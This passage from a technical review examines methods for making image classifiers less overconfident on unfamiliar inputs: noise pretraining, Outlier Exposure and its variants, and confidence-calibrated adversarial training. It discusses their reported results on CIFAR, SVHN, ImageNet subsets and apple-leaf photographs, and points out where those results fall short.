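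Cheon and Paik tested fully connected ReLU networks with two to six layers, trained on 500 to 32,000 images from CIFAR-10. Before any training, the networks were confident on noise and favoured some classes. After the pretraining, their confidence was close to 0.1 on noise and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, which they had not yet seen. When they then learned to classify CIFAR-10, their confidence stayed closer to their accuracy than that of networks without pretraining, at every depth and training set size. The benefit was largest for deep networks with few training images. Across ten networks, the pretraining significantly lowered the calibration error and raised the AUROC against SVHN.

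Cheon and Paik conclude that random initialization is an underlying cause of overconfidence and that the pretraining brings confidence close to chance across the whole input space. They mapped the input space only for a small network with two inputs, and only for values between −1 and 1. The theorem about ReLU networks still applies far outside that square. The later training on images also has no loss term that keeps confidence on noise low.

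*Nature Machine Intelligence* published Cheon and Paik's study online on April 9, 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), a press release from KAIST, the university where they did the work. KAIST expects the technique to be useful for initializing nearly all deep learning models. However, Cheon and Paik acknowledge in their preprint that they used simple tasks and small networks and did not validate the method on benchmarks or in real applications.

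SVHN is also an easy test of whether noise training helps a CIFAR-10 classifier with real outliers. CEDA and ACET improved Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier on no other set of real images, including photographs of other objects. Cheon and Paik did not test their trained networks on CIFAR-100 or similar photographs, or use an attack to search for confident inputs.

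## Experiments with large sets of real images as outliers

After noise training, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues was still as confident as before on photographs of other objects. Outlier Exposure (OE) uses photographs instead of noise as the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether training for low confidence on one large, varied collection also lowers confidence on kinds of outliers that are not in the collection.

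### The Outlier Exposure experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues first trained ordinary classifiers, which for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were 40-layer wide residual networks trained for 100 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned copies for 10 more passes with the OE penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$. The outliers were web photographs of 32 by 32 pixels from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that also occur in CIFAR. They used the same outliers for a classifier of SVHN house numbers. For Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes at 64 by 64 pixels) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene), which have larger images, the outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 categories, excluding the 1,000 categories of standard ImageNet.

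To set $\lambda$ without the test outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues used uniform noise and distorted training images, such as averages of two images or images with shuffled patches. The results are averages of ten runs, and FPR95 is again the share of normal images that the detector wrongly flags.

Fine-tuning lowered the average FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.3% to 14.0% on Tiny ImageNet. It also lowered it from 63.5% to 28.2% on Places365 and from 6.3% to 0.1% on SVHN. The gains were smaller with a second architecture that had no residual connections (28.4% to 14.0% on CIFAR-10). Training with the penalty from the start lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 6.15% but took longer.

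The averages hide large differences between the test sets. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for the two CIFAR classifiers.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 0.7 | 54.3 | 12.1 |
| Noise with two pixel values | 47.6 | 0.5 | 39.0 | 17.1 |
| Blobs with sharp edges | 16.2 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 12.1 |
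| Textures | 42.8 | 12.2 | 71.5 | 54.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.8 | 4.8 | 69.3 | 42.9 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 47.5 | 17.3 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 38.7 | 12.1 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 43.5 | 28.0 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Average | 34.9 | 9.5 | 62.7 | 38.5 |

Both classifiers became much better at detecting noise, although the only outliers they had trained on were photographs. Three of the eight test sets are synthetic, and they account for much of the average gain. On the five sets of real images, the FPR95 fell from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classifier therefore still flags more than half of CIFAR-100 images as outliers when its threshold is set to detect 95% of the real outliers.

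Each CIFAR classifier did worst at detecting images from the other CIFAR dataset. The AUROC of the CIFAR-10 classifier against CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.879 to 0.933. The AUROC of the CIFAR-100 classifier against CIFAR-10 images barely changed, from 0.754 to 0.757, and its AUPR fell slightly. The Places365 classifier also failed to improve on a test set of 69 kinds of scene that it had not trained on. Its FPR95 on these was 87.3% before fine-tuning and 87.5% after, whereas on house numbers it fell from 19.9% to zero.

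Training on photographs as outliers doesn't always help with noise either. The Tiny ImageNet classifier became nearly perfect at detecting blobs, scenes and house numbers, but its FPR95 was 45.4% on Gaussian noise and only fell from 51.7% to 49.0% on noise with two pixel values. Part of the problem with Gaussian noise was the score, because the AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.971 when Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the confidence with the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which takes all classes into account.

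OE also improved calibration on a mixture of equal numbers of normal images and outliers, where every prediction on an outlier counted as wrong. After temperature scaling, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.4 percentage points for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 9.3 for the one trained with OE. Temperature scaling alone can't produce this improvement, because it changes the confidence on normal images and outliers together.

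### Size, diversity and difficulty of the outliers

The auxiliary collection does not have to be huge. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned so briefly that they often used only about 1% of the 80 million images, and they found that 50,000 images gave almost the same detection performance.

To measure the effect of diversity, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with some of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten of these classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and more classes barely helped. It was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with Tiny Images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if they used every image, the step from ten classes to thirty also tripled the number of images, and this experiment alone can't separate the effect of diversity from that of size.

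Another of their results better separates the effect of the number of outlier images from the effect of variety. A CIFAR-100 classifier that used CIFAR-10 as its outliers hardly improved on the ordinary classifier. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, the same number that was nearly enough when the images came from Tiny Images, but they show only ten kinds of object.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving more weight to difficult outliers. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of noise and other images without plausible local structure. This suggests that training should not use only outliers close to the normal data, since easy outliers cover parts of the input space that hard ones don't.

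### Cues that carry over and cues that mark the dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the classifier learns general cues for unfamiliar inputs, and that these cues also work on new kinds of outliers. The SVHN results support this, because the classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers detected emojis and photographed letters almost perfectly.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the classifier can instead learn what distinguishes one dataset from another. Two datasets may differ in sharpness, colour balance or resizing method, and a network can use these differences without learning anything about the objects. It would then fail on outliers that lack these features. They add that images from the web often show objects from the classifier's own classes, and that removing these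 images by hand is laborious.

Their remedy sorts the auxiliary images during training. After a warm-up period, they set two thresholds based on the scores of the labelled images. An auxiliary image that scores above the upper threshold joins the labelled data with its predicted class, one that scores below the lower threshold serves as an outlier, and the method discards the rest. Peng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks whose auxiliary data include images from the normal classes, but these results don't show which of the two problems caused the earlier methods to do worse.

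Hendrycks and colleagues saw the problem themselves when they applied OE to text. They used Wikipedia sentences as outliers, and detection improved significantly once they filtered these to look more like the normal data. Without the filtering, they write, the network may find "easy-to-learn cues" that satisfy the training objective in unintended ways.

Their CIFAR experiments were less exposed to this problem, because the CIFAR images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, as did the outliers. Both sets therefore had the same resolution and came from the same kind of web search, so the network had to rely more on what the images show. The CIFAR-100 test images also came from that collection, which made them more similar to the training outliers than most new images would be.

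The creators of Tiny Images withdrew the collection in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and images, although some researchers still use copies. Later results with other outliers show how much the earlier results depended on Tiny Images. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR with outliers from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't overlap with the CIFAR or test classes. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 classes of standard ImageNet as outliers.

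They distinguish near outliers, which resemble the training data, from far ones. For CIFAR, the near outliers came from the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones were images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Their FPR95, like that of Hein and colleagues, is the share of outliers that the classifier accepts, so it is not comparable with the figures above.

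| Trained on | Test outliers | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, OE | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 0.880 | 0.948 |
| | far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| | far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| | far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 0.901 | 0.882 |

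The CIFAR-10 results support the claim that cues learned from one kind of outlier carry over to others. Training on small photographs of objects more than halved the share of far outliers that the classifier accepted, even though the far outliers included digits and textures.

The CIFAR-100 results support the objection. OE helped much more with near outliers than with far ones, and one of the two near sets, Tiny ImageNet, came from the same dataset as the training outliers. The average AUROC over the near sets was 0.883. If the classifier separated Tiny ImageNet perfectly, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be 0.766, close to the 0.757 that Hendrycks and colleagues measured with Tiny Images as outliers. Other pairs of values give the same average, so this calculation does not prove that the gain came entirely from Tiny ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a perfect score on Tiny ImageNet would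 leave an AUROC of 0.896 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.933 in the earlier study.

On ImageNet-200, OE was hardly better than ordinary training, and the AUROC on far outliers fell. In the 2018 study, by contrast, OE cut FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet from 66.3% to 14.0%. A large gain on small images therefore doesn't guarantee one on larger images. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, because the two experiments differ in image size, network, outliers and the definition of FPR95, and the near outliers for ImageNet-200 come from collections designed to be difficult.

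### How few outliers can suffice

Some tasks need far fewer than fifty thousand outlier images. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues studied anomaly detection, where the detector only has to tell whether an image belongs to a single group of normal data. They treated each class of a dataset in turn as normal and used all the other classes as test anomalies. The training outliers came from other collections, such as ImageNet-22K without the standard ImageNet categories.

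The experiments compared an ordinary two-class classifier, which separates normal images from outliers, with hypersphere classification, which trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point and outliers away from it. Unlike the two-class classifier, hypersphere classification has a built-in bias toward a compact normal region, so one would expect it to work better when trained with only a few unrepresentative outliers.

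On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, the two-class classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.977 with all the outliers, and hypersphere classification reached 0.973. The best earlier method, which uses no outliers, reached 0.916, and the two-class classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat it. Hypersphere classification did better than the two-class classifier only with very few outliers, up to about 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on the ImageNet classes.

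Liznerski and colleagues also trained with a single outlier, which they selected with an evolutionary search. On ten ImageNet classes, hypersphere classification reached an AUROC of 0.793 with the best image, and the two-class classifier reached 0.755. For hypersphere classification, the best image worked about as well as 32 random ones. With the worst image, the two-class classifier's AUROC was 0.263, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The search measured each candidate's AUROC on the test data, so these values show how much one image can help or harm, not how well a person could do by choosing an image in advance.

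The number of outliers needed depends on the task. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as normal and tested on the remaining class, both methods needed more outliers because the normal images were more varied. This setting is closer to that of a classifier with many classes. Random photographs were of little use when the anomalies were subtle. On photographs of manufactured parts with defects, the two-class classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.66 and hypersphere classification about 0.70, while the best specialized method reached about 0.99. Adding more outliers made almost no difference there, because photographs of unrelated objects don't show what the defects look like.

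Pretraining can make outliers unnecessary for natural images. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to compare each image with the phrases "a photo of a" followed by the class name and "a photo of something". Without further training, CLIP reached an AUROC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9988 on the 30 ImageNet classes. On handwritten digits it reached only 0.590, which fine-tuning with outliers raised to 0.960.

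### Adaptive targets

OE trains the classifier to make a uniform prediction on every outlier. Wan and colleagues argue that this discards useful information about how much an outlier resembles each class, a problem they call "over-softening". For example, a photograph of a school bus is an outlier for a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck, but it resembles a truck more than a cat.

They derive the effect from the gradient. For a small step size $\eta$, one gradient step on the OE penalty changes the difference between two logits by

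$$-\eta\,(p_i - p_j)$$

so the differences between all classes shrink, including those that reflect real similarity. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the classifier's own prediction. It applies temperature scaling with a temperature $T$ and uses the result $q$ as the target. The change in the logit difference is then

$$-\eta\,\big[(p_i - p_j) - (q_i - q_j)\big]$$

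which is smaller because $q$ has the same order of classes as $p$.

Suppose the logits for the school bus are 3 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The prediction is 0.84 for truck, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for cat. With $T = 2$, the target is 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, whereas the OE target would be 0.33 for each class.

AOE learns $T$ during training and keeps it between 1 and 10. One loss term pushes the softened prediction toward the uniform distribution, which raises $T$. Another pushes the classifier's prediction toward the softened one. Wan and colleagues either train the network and $T$ together or alternate between them. In their experiments, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then decreased slowly, but the result depended significantly on its starting value. The method discards $T$ after training, so classifying a new image takes the same amount of computation as with OE.

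The theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. Wan and colleagues measure separation as the average confidence on normal images minus the average confidence on outliers. If confidence on normal images stays the same, this difference is largest when every outlier gets the uniform prediction. Over-softening the training outliers can therefore do harm only through its effects on normal images or new outliers, and the theorem is an upper bound that does not describe these effects.

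With $T > 1$, AOE also has the same end point as OE, the uniform prediction. A prediction equals its own softened copy only if all its logits are equal, so the second loss term still moves predictions toward uniform, but more slowly than OE does. The class relations remain because training stops or $T$ falls back toward 1, not because the loss preserves them in the long run.

The experiments give some support for the method. The table compares the FPR95, again the share of outliers accepted, for different targets on the outliers. The last row is AOE with joint training.

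| Target on the outliers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (OE) | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| One random class | 20.5% | 15.5% | 31.0% | 51.2% |
| Random probabilities | 19.2% | 14.0% | 30.4% | 50.2% |
| Softened prediction, $T = 4.5$ | 18.7% | 11.4% | 31.9% | 46.3% |
| Softened prediction, learned $T$ | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% |

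AOE did best in every column, but its gain over OE was below three points except on the far outliers of CIFAR-100. Results on those outliers varied a lot, with a standard deviation between runs of 2.8 points for OE and 9.6 for the fixed temperature. Random probabilities, which contain no information about class relations, achieved more than half of AOE's improvement. Using uniformly drawn random classes gives the OE loss on average, but it also did 3.6 points better than OE, which suggests that differences of this size can be chance.

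On ImageNet-200, joint training lowered the FPR95 from 52.6% to 50.8% on near outliers and from 35.2% to 33.1% on far ones. Some of the gains in the paper's abstract are larger because it reports the better result from the two training modes for each figure. For the far outliers of CIFAR-100, for example, it reports the 45.7% from alternating training.

The choice of network mattered more than the training target. On the far outliers of CIFAR-100, plain OE had an FPR95 of 54.8% with the 18-layer residual network and 36.3% with a wide residual network. With the wide network, AOE lowered this only to 35.0%. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE loses its advantage when the outliers have little in common with the normal classes, because the softened predictions are then nearly uniform.

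### Outliers blended with training images

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) uses mixup to create training inputs between normal images and outliers. Mixup gives the normal image weight $t$ and the outlier weight $1-t$, and combines their targets with the same weights. The outlier's target is the uniform prediction, so with ten classes and $t = 0.7$, the combined target is 0.73 for the correct class and 0.03 for each of the others. The classifier's confidence should therefore fall gradually as the input moves from a normal image to an outlier.

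Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blend the logits of the two images instead of their pixels. They also test a penalty on the distance between the blended logits and the logits of the blended image, which makes the network behave more linearly between the two images.

They trained 50-layer residual networks on photographs of birds, aircraft and butterflies and held out some classes of each dataset as test outliers. For training outliers, they used WebVision, a set of about 2.4 million web images, with images of birds, aircraft and butterflies removed. The table gives the results for blending weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with FPR95 in percent.

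| Method | AUROC, birds | FPR95, birds | AUROC, aircraft | FPR95, aircraft | AUROC, butterflies | FPR95, butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 0.993 | 3.5 | 0.995 | 1.2 | 0.995 | 1.4 |
| MixOE with the penalty | 0.998 | 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.994 | 1.6 |
| Blended logits | 0.976 | 12.8 | 0.985 | 5.9 | 0.992 | 3.5 |
| Blended logits with the penalty | 0.998 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.995 | 1.0 |

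Blending the logits alone was worse than MixOE on all three datasets. The penalty caused most of the improvement, and it also helped MixOE, except on butterflies. But it lowered the accuracy of MixOE on birds from 84.9% to 79.6%.

These scores are remarkably high for telling unseen species from known ones, given how hard it is to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The comparison includes neither plain OE nor an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show how much blending contributed.

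MixOE performed poorly in the experiments of Wan and colleagues. Its FPR95 on the near outliers of CIFAR-10 was 51.5%, compared with 19.8% for OE and 48.2% for the ordinary classifier. It also did worse than the ordinary classifier on the far outliers of CIFAR-100 (63.9% against 58.7%). Adding AOE's targets helped, but the FPR95 on the near outliers of CIFAR-10 was still 47.1%. A blended photograph of 32 by 32 pixels may be too coarse to show what lies between two objects, though neither study tests this.

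### A test on photographs of apple leaves

Most of these experiments use standard datasets. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested OE on a practical task, classifying apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The dataset has 15,675 photographs, of which 8,527 were for training. Shah fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network, pretrained on ImageNet, on the leaves.

The training outliers were only 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, which contains unfamiliar objects that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The test outliers were photographs of cars, textures and flowers. Flowers matter most in an orchard, because a detector that mistakes them for diseased leaves would be unreliable.

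Shah also tested energy-based fine-tuning. The energy of an input is $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which is high when all the logits are low. The method pushes the energy of leaves below one threshold and the energy of outliers above another. Unlike softmax confidence, the energy depends on the absolute size of the logits.

| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
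| Ordinary classifier | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class, no outliers | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| OE | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

With only 1,600 outliers, none chosen for the task, OE improved greatly on the ordinary classifier. On flowers, it was only slightly better than a classifier with separate outputs trained without outliers. The size of its improvement over the ordinary classifier on flowers is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives the ordinary classifier an AUROC of 0.58, not 0.415.

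The extra class separated all three test sets almost perfectly. Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start. But OE and energy-based fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, only later in training. The classifier with the extra class also started from the ImageNet weights instead of the finished leaf classifier and used a different loss, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences produced the better result. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, had found that classifiers with an extra class for outliers performed worse than those with uniform targets.

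Cars were about as hard to reject as flowers for most methods, although they look nothing like leaves to a person. In Shah's experiments with about 10,000 leaf images, training with OE from the start did not converge stably, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that it worked better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked with a lower learning rate and an initial period of ordinary classification training. A large $\lambda$ combined with a high learning rate made the classifier predict nearly uniform probabilities for the leaves as well as the outliers.

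## Lowering confidence on perturbed training images

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) lowers confidence on altered copies of the training images, rather than on noise or photographs of things outside the classifier's classes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) proposed it in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* to fix a weakness of ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training protects a classifier against the kind of attack it was trained on, but an attacker who makes slightly larger changes, or measures their size differently, often succeeds on almost every image.

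### How CCAT trains and rejects

CCAT changes ordinary adversarial training in two places, the attack and the target. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and leave half of it unaltered.
2. For each image $x$ with label $y$ in the other half, run PGD to find the change $\delta$ within the epsilon-ball that gives any wrong class the highest possible probability, $\max_{k\neq y} p_k(x+\delta)$.
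3. Measure the size of the change, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and compute the weight $w$ of the true label:

$$w(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right\}\right)^{10}$$

4. Give class $y$ the target probability $w + (1-w)/K$ and every other class $(1-w)/K$.
5. Update the weights of the network on the cross-entropy of both halves, using the ordinary labels for the unaltered half.

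The exponent makes the true label fade quickly. With ten classes, the targets are:

| Size of the change, as a share of $\epsilon$ | Weight of the true label | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At the edge of the ball, the target is uniform, so the loss equals the OE penalty. CCAT therefore resembles ACET with training images in place of outliers, except that the penalty's weight increases with distance from the image. It also resembles label smoothing, but label smoothing mixes the same small amount of the uniform distribution into every label.

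In step 2, CCAT searches for an input that gets a wrong class with high confidence, because a classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs would still misclassify it. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the input with the lowest probability for the correct class. That input may have a low probability for every class, in which case the classifier would reject it.

At test time, the classifier rejects every input whose confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues used 1,000 held-out test images to set the threshold so that the classifier keeps 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

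They also tried exponents from 1 to 12. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack fell from 72.4% with an exponent of 1 to 63.0% with 10, and 12 gave no further gain. On SVHN, it was 35.8% with an exponent of 4, 32.8% with 6, 42.3% with 8 and 38.5% with 10. These jumps suggest that the results vary considerably between training runs. They kept 10 for both datasets because it generalized better to attacks that the classifier had not trained on.

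### Why a uniform prediction might extend beyond the ball

Ordinary adversarial training optimizes the network for confident, correct predictions throughout the epsilon-ball around each training image, but it doesn't constrain how the network extends those predictions outside the ball. Stutz and colleagues argue that confident predictions can't sensibly be extended. If the network stays confident as inputs move from an image of a 2 towards an image of a 7, it has to switch abruptly from "2" to "7" somewhere between them, and an attacker only needs to find that place. Most inputs in between also belong to neither class.

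A uniform prediction can extend in all directions without contradicting another uniform prediction. The exponent in the weight helps because it keeps the true label's weight below 0.03 from 30% of the radius outward, so the target is almost constant there. A network that has learned this target already gives nearly constant predictions before the edge of the ball, and nothing in the training raises its confidence again further out, except near another training image.

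This argument is about what networks tend to do, and nothing in the loss enforces that behavior. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also applies to these networks, so along almost every ray the flat region must eventually end. How far it extends within the range of valid pixel values has to be measured.

### Two points that adversarial training must confuse

Stutz and colleagues also prove that ordinary adversarial training can be forced to make mistakes that CCAT can avoid. In their example, the input is a single number, either 0 or $\epsilon$. A share $p_0$ of the data lies at 0. The input 0 always belongs to class 2 and $\epsilon$ always belongs to class 1, so a perfect classifier exists.

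Each input lies in the epsilon-ball of the other, so during adversarial training the attacker can turn either one into the other. Training therefore pushes the classifier toward both labels at both points. The loss is lowest when the classifier makes the same prediction at both, with probability $p_0$ for class 2. It then always predicts the more common class and misclassifies a fraction $\min\{p_0, 1-p_0\}$ of the data. Mixing in an equal number of clean examples doesn't change the solution.

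In CCAT, the attacked copies have a weaker label. At the point 0, the classifier sees the clean examples of class 2, with total weight $p_0$, and the attacked copies of the other point, with total weight $1-p_0$. Let $w$ be the weight of the true label at distance $\epsilon$. With two classes, the copies have a target of $(1+w)/2$ for class 1 and $(1-w)/2$ for class 2, so class 2 gets more weight in total than class 1 exactly when

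$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\,\frac{1-w}{2} \;>\; (1-p_0)\,\frac{1+w}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w < \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The same calculation at the point $\epsilon$ gives $w < (1-p_0)/p_0$. If both conditions hold, the ideal CCAT classifier makes no mistakes. With 80% of the data at 0, $w$ has to be below 0.25. The formula in step 3 sets $w$ to 0 at distance $\epsilon$, so the condition always holds.

The drawback is lower confidence on the rarer class. With $p_0 = 0.8$ and $w = 0$, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 at the point 0 but only 0.60 at $\epsilon$. With $p_0 = 0.99$, the probability at $\epsilon$ falls to 0.505, barely above the uniform 0.5, so almost any useful confidence threshold would reject that point. The proof counts errors without a threshold, so it does not account for these rejections.

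The example also gives little evidence of how often real images conflict in this way. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, one CIFAR-10 photograph lies in the ball of another only if the two differ by at most about 8 of 255 grey levels in each of their 3,072 values. This hardly ever happens for photographs of different classes, so the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes on CIFAR-10 probably has other causes as well.

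### Errors among the inputs that pass the threshold

The usual measure of robustness is the share of test images for which an attacker can find a misclassified input in the epsilon-ball. It treats a low-confidence mistake like a confident one, so it can't credit a classifier for rejecting. Stutz and colleagues replace it with the confidence-thresholded robust error. For a threshold $\tau$ and $N$ test images, with $c$ for the confidence, $f$ for the predicted class and $\mathbb{1}$ for an indicator that is 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise, it is

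$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\; c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\ \mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n]}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}$$

The denominator counts the test images for which some input in the ball passes the threshold. The numerator counts those for which such an input is also misclassified. If 950 of 1,000 test images have an input in the ball that passes, and for 380 of them the attacker finds one that passes and is misclassified, the error is $380/950$, or 40%. The other 50 images, for which the classifier rejects every input in the ball, are not counted. With $\tau = 0$, the formula gives the usual robust error.

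Almost all of CCAT's robustness comes from rejecting low-confidence inputs. Against one strong attack, adding a confidence threshold reduced its error from 91.0% to 38.5% on SVHN and from 95.0% to 63.0% on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained classifier hardly benefited, with error falling from 56.9% to 54.9% on SVHN and from 61.3% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10. Attackers can easily change a CCAT classifier's label, but the wrong label usually has low confidence.

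The measure also favors rejection, because a rejected altered image doesn't count as an error. On a version of CIFAR-10 with common corruptions such as blur and noise, CCAT rejected all images with added Gaussian noise and therefore had an error of 0% on them. Adversarial training had an error of about 15% on the images it accepted. A person would still recognize many of the noisy images, so CCAT's 0% error would not help a system that has to label them.

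### Results on trained and untrained attacks

Stutz and colleagues trained 20-layer residual networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Both CCAT and the adversarial training it was compared with used batches of half clean and half attacked images. During training, attacks could change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST and 0.03 for the others. At test time, attackers could also make larger changes or use changes bounded in the $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ or $\ell_0$ norm. The $\ell_1$ norm measures the sum of the sizes of the changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm measures the number of changed pixels. In another test, the attacker could repaint a border two or three pixels wide.

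The table gives the thresholded robust error in percent on 1,000 test images, counting the worst input any attack found for each image. The noise row gives the share of attacked noise images that the classifier accepted.

| Attack | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attack | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
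| Larger radius (0.4 or 0.06) | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| $\ell_1$ | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| $\ell_0$ | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Repainted border | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Attacked noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

On attacks that neither classifier had trained on, CCAT did better in every row, often by a wide margin. For example, the $\ell_2$ attack on SVHN fooled the adversarially trained classifier on practically every image and the CCAT classifier on 29.0%. On the attack used in training, CCAT did better on SVHN but worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

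The CIFAR-10 result looks worse for CCAT without the images that a classifier gets wrong before any attack. The thresholded robust error includes these mistakes, and adversarial training makes more of them. If we count only successful attacks on correctly classified images, the attacker succeeded on 47.6% with adversarial training and 59.9% with CCAT.

If the extrapolation argument holds, CCAT should do well at a larger radius, but the results varied by dataset. On MNIST, a radius of 0.4 raised CCAT's error only from 7.4% to 11.9%, while adversarial training failed on every image. On SVHN, CCAT's error rose by 14 points at twice the training radius. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 92.4%, about the same as for adversarial training. Over all the untrained $\ell_p$ attacks and the border combined, CCAT's worst-case error was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure falls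 to 77.6% without the larger radius. Adversarial training had an error of at least 99% in each of these comparisons.

Other methods did better on the trained CIFAR-10 attack. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable trade-off between accuracy and robustness, had an error of 43.5% on that attack and 81.0% at twice the radius. But the TRADES network had about ten times as many weights, and its error on the $\ell_2$ attack was 70.9%, compared with 52.2% for CCAT. Two detectors that analyse the features of an ordinary classifier were far worse on the trained attack, with errors above 90% on CIFAR-10.

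### Attacked noise and blends of two digits

CCAT accepted none of the attacked noise images on any of the three datasets, although it had never trained on noise. Stutz and colleagues started from uniform noise and ran PGD to raise the confidence within a ball of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 radius is a tenth of the one Hein and colleagues used, so the 0% does not show that CCAT resists attacks on noise better than ACET, which accepted 0.8% of the images in the larger ball.

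One likely reason for the good result is that the attacked training images contain something like noise. PGD adds a fine, irregular pattern to a photograph, and CCAT trains the network to have low confidence on images with such a pattern. Stutz and colleagues use the same similarity to explain why CCAT rejects images with Gaussian noise. The result may not hold for smooth noise, such as the blurred images of Hein and colleagues, because it lacks this pattern.

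A plot of blended digits supports the extrapolation argument more directly. Stutz and colleagues gradually changed an MNIST test image of a 2 into one of a 7. The adversarially trained classifier was highly confident for nearly the whole transition and switched class abruptly. The CCAT classifier quickly fell to a uniform prediction and became confident again only close to the 7.

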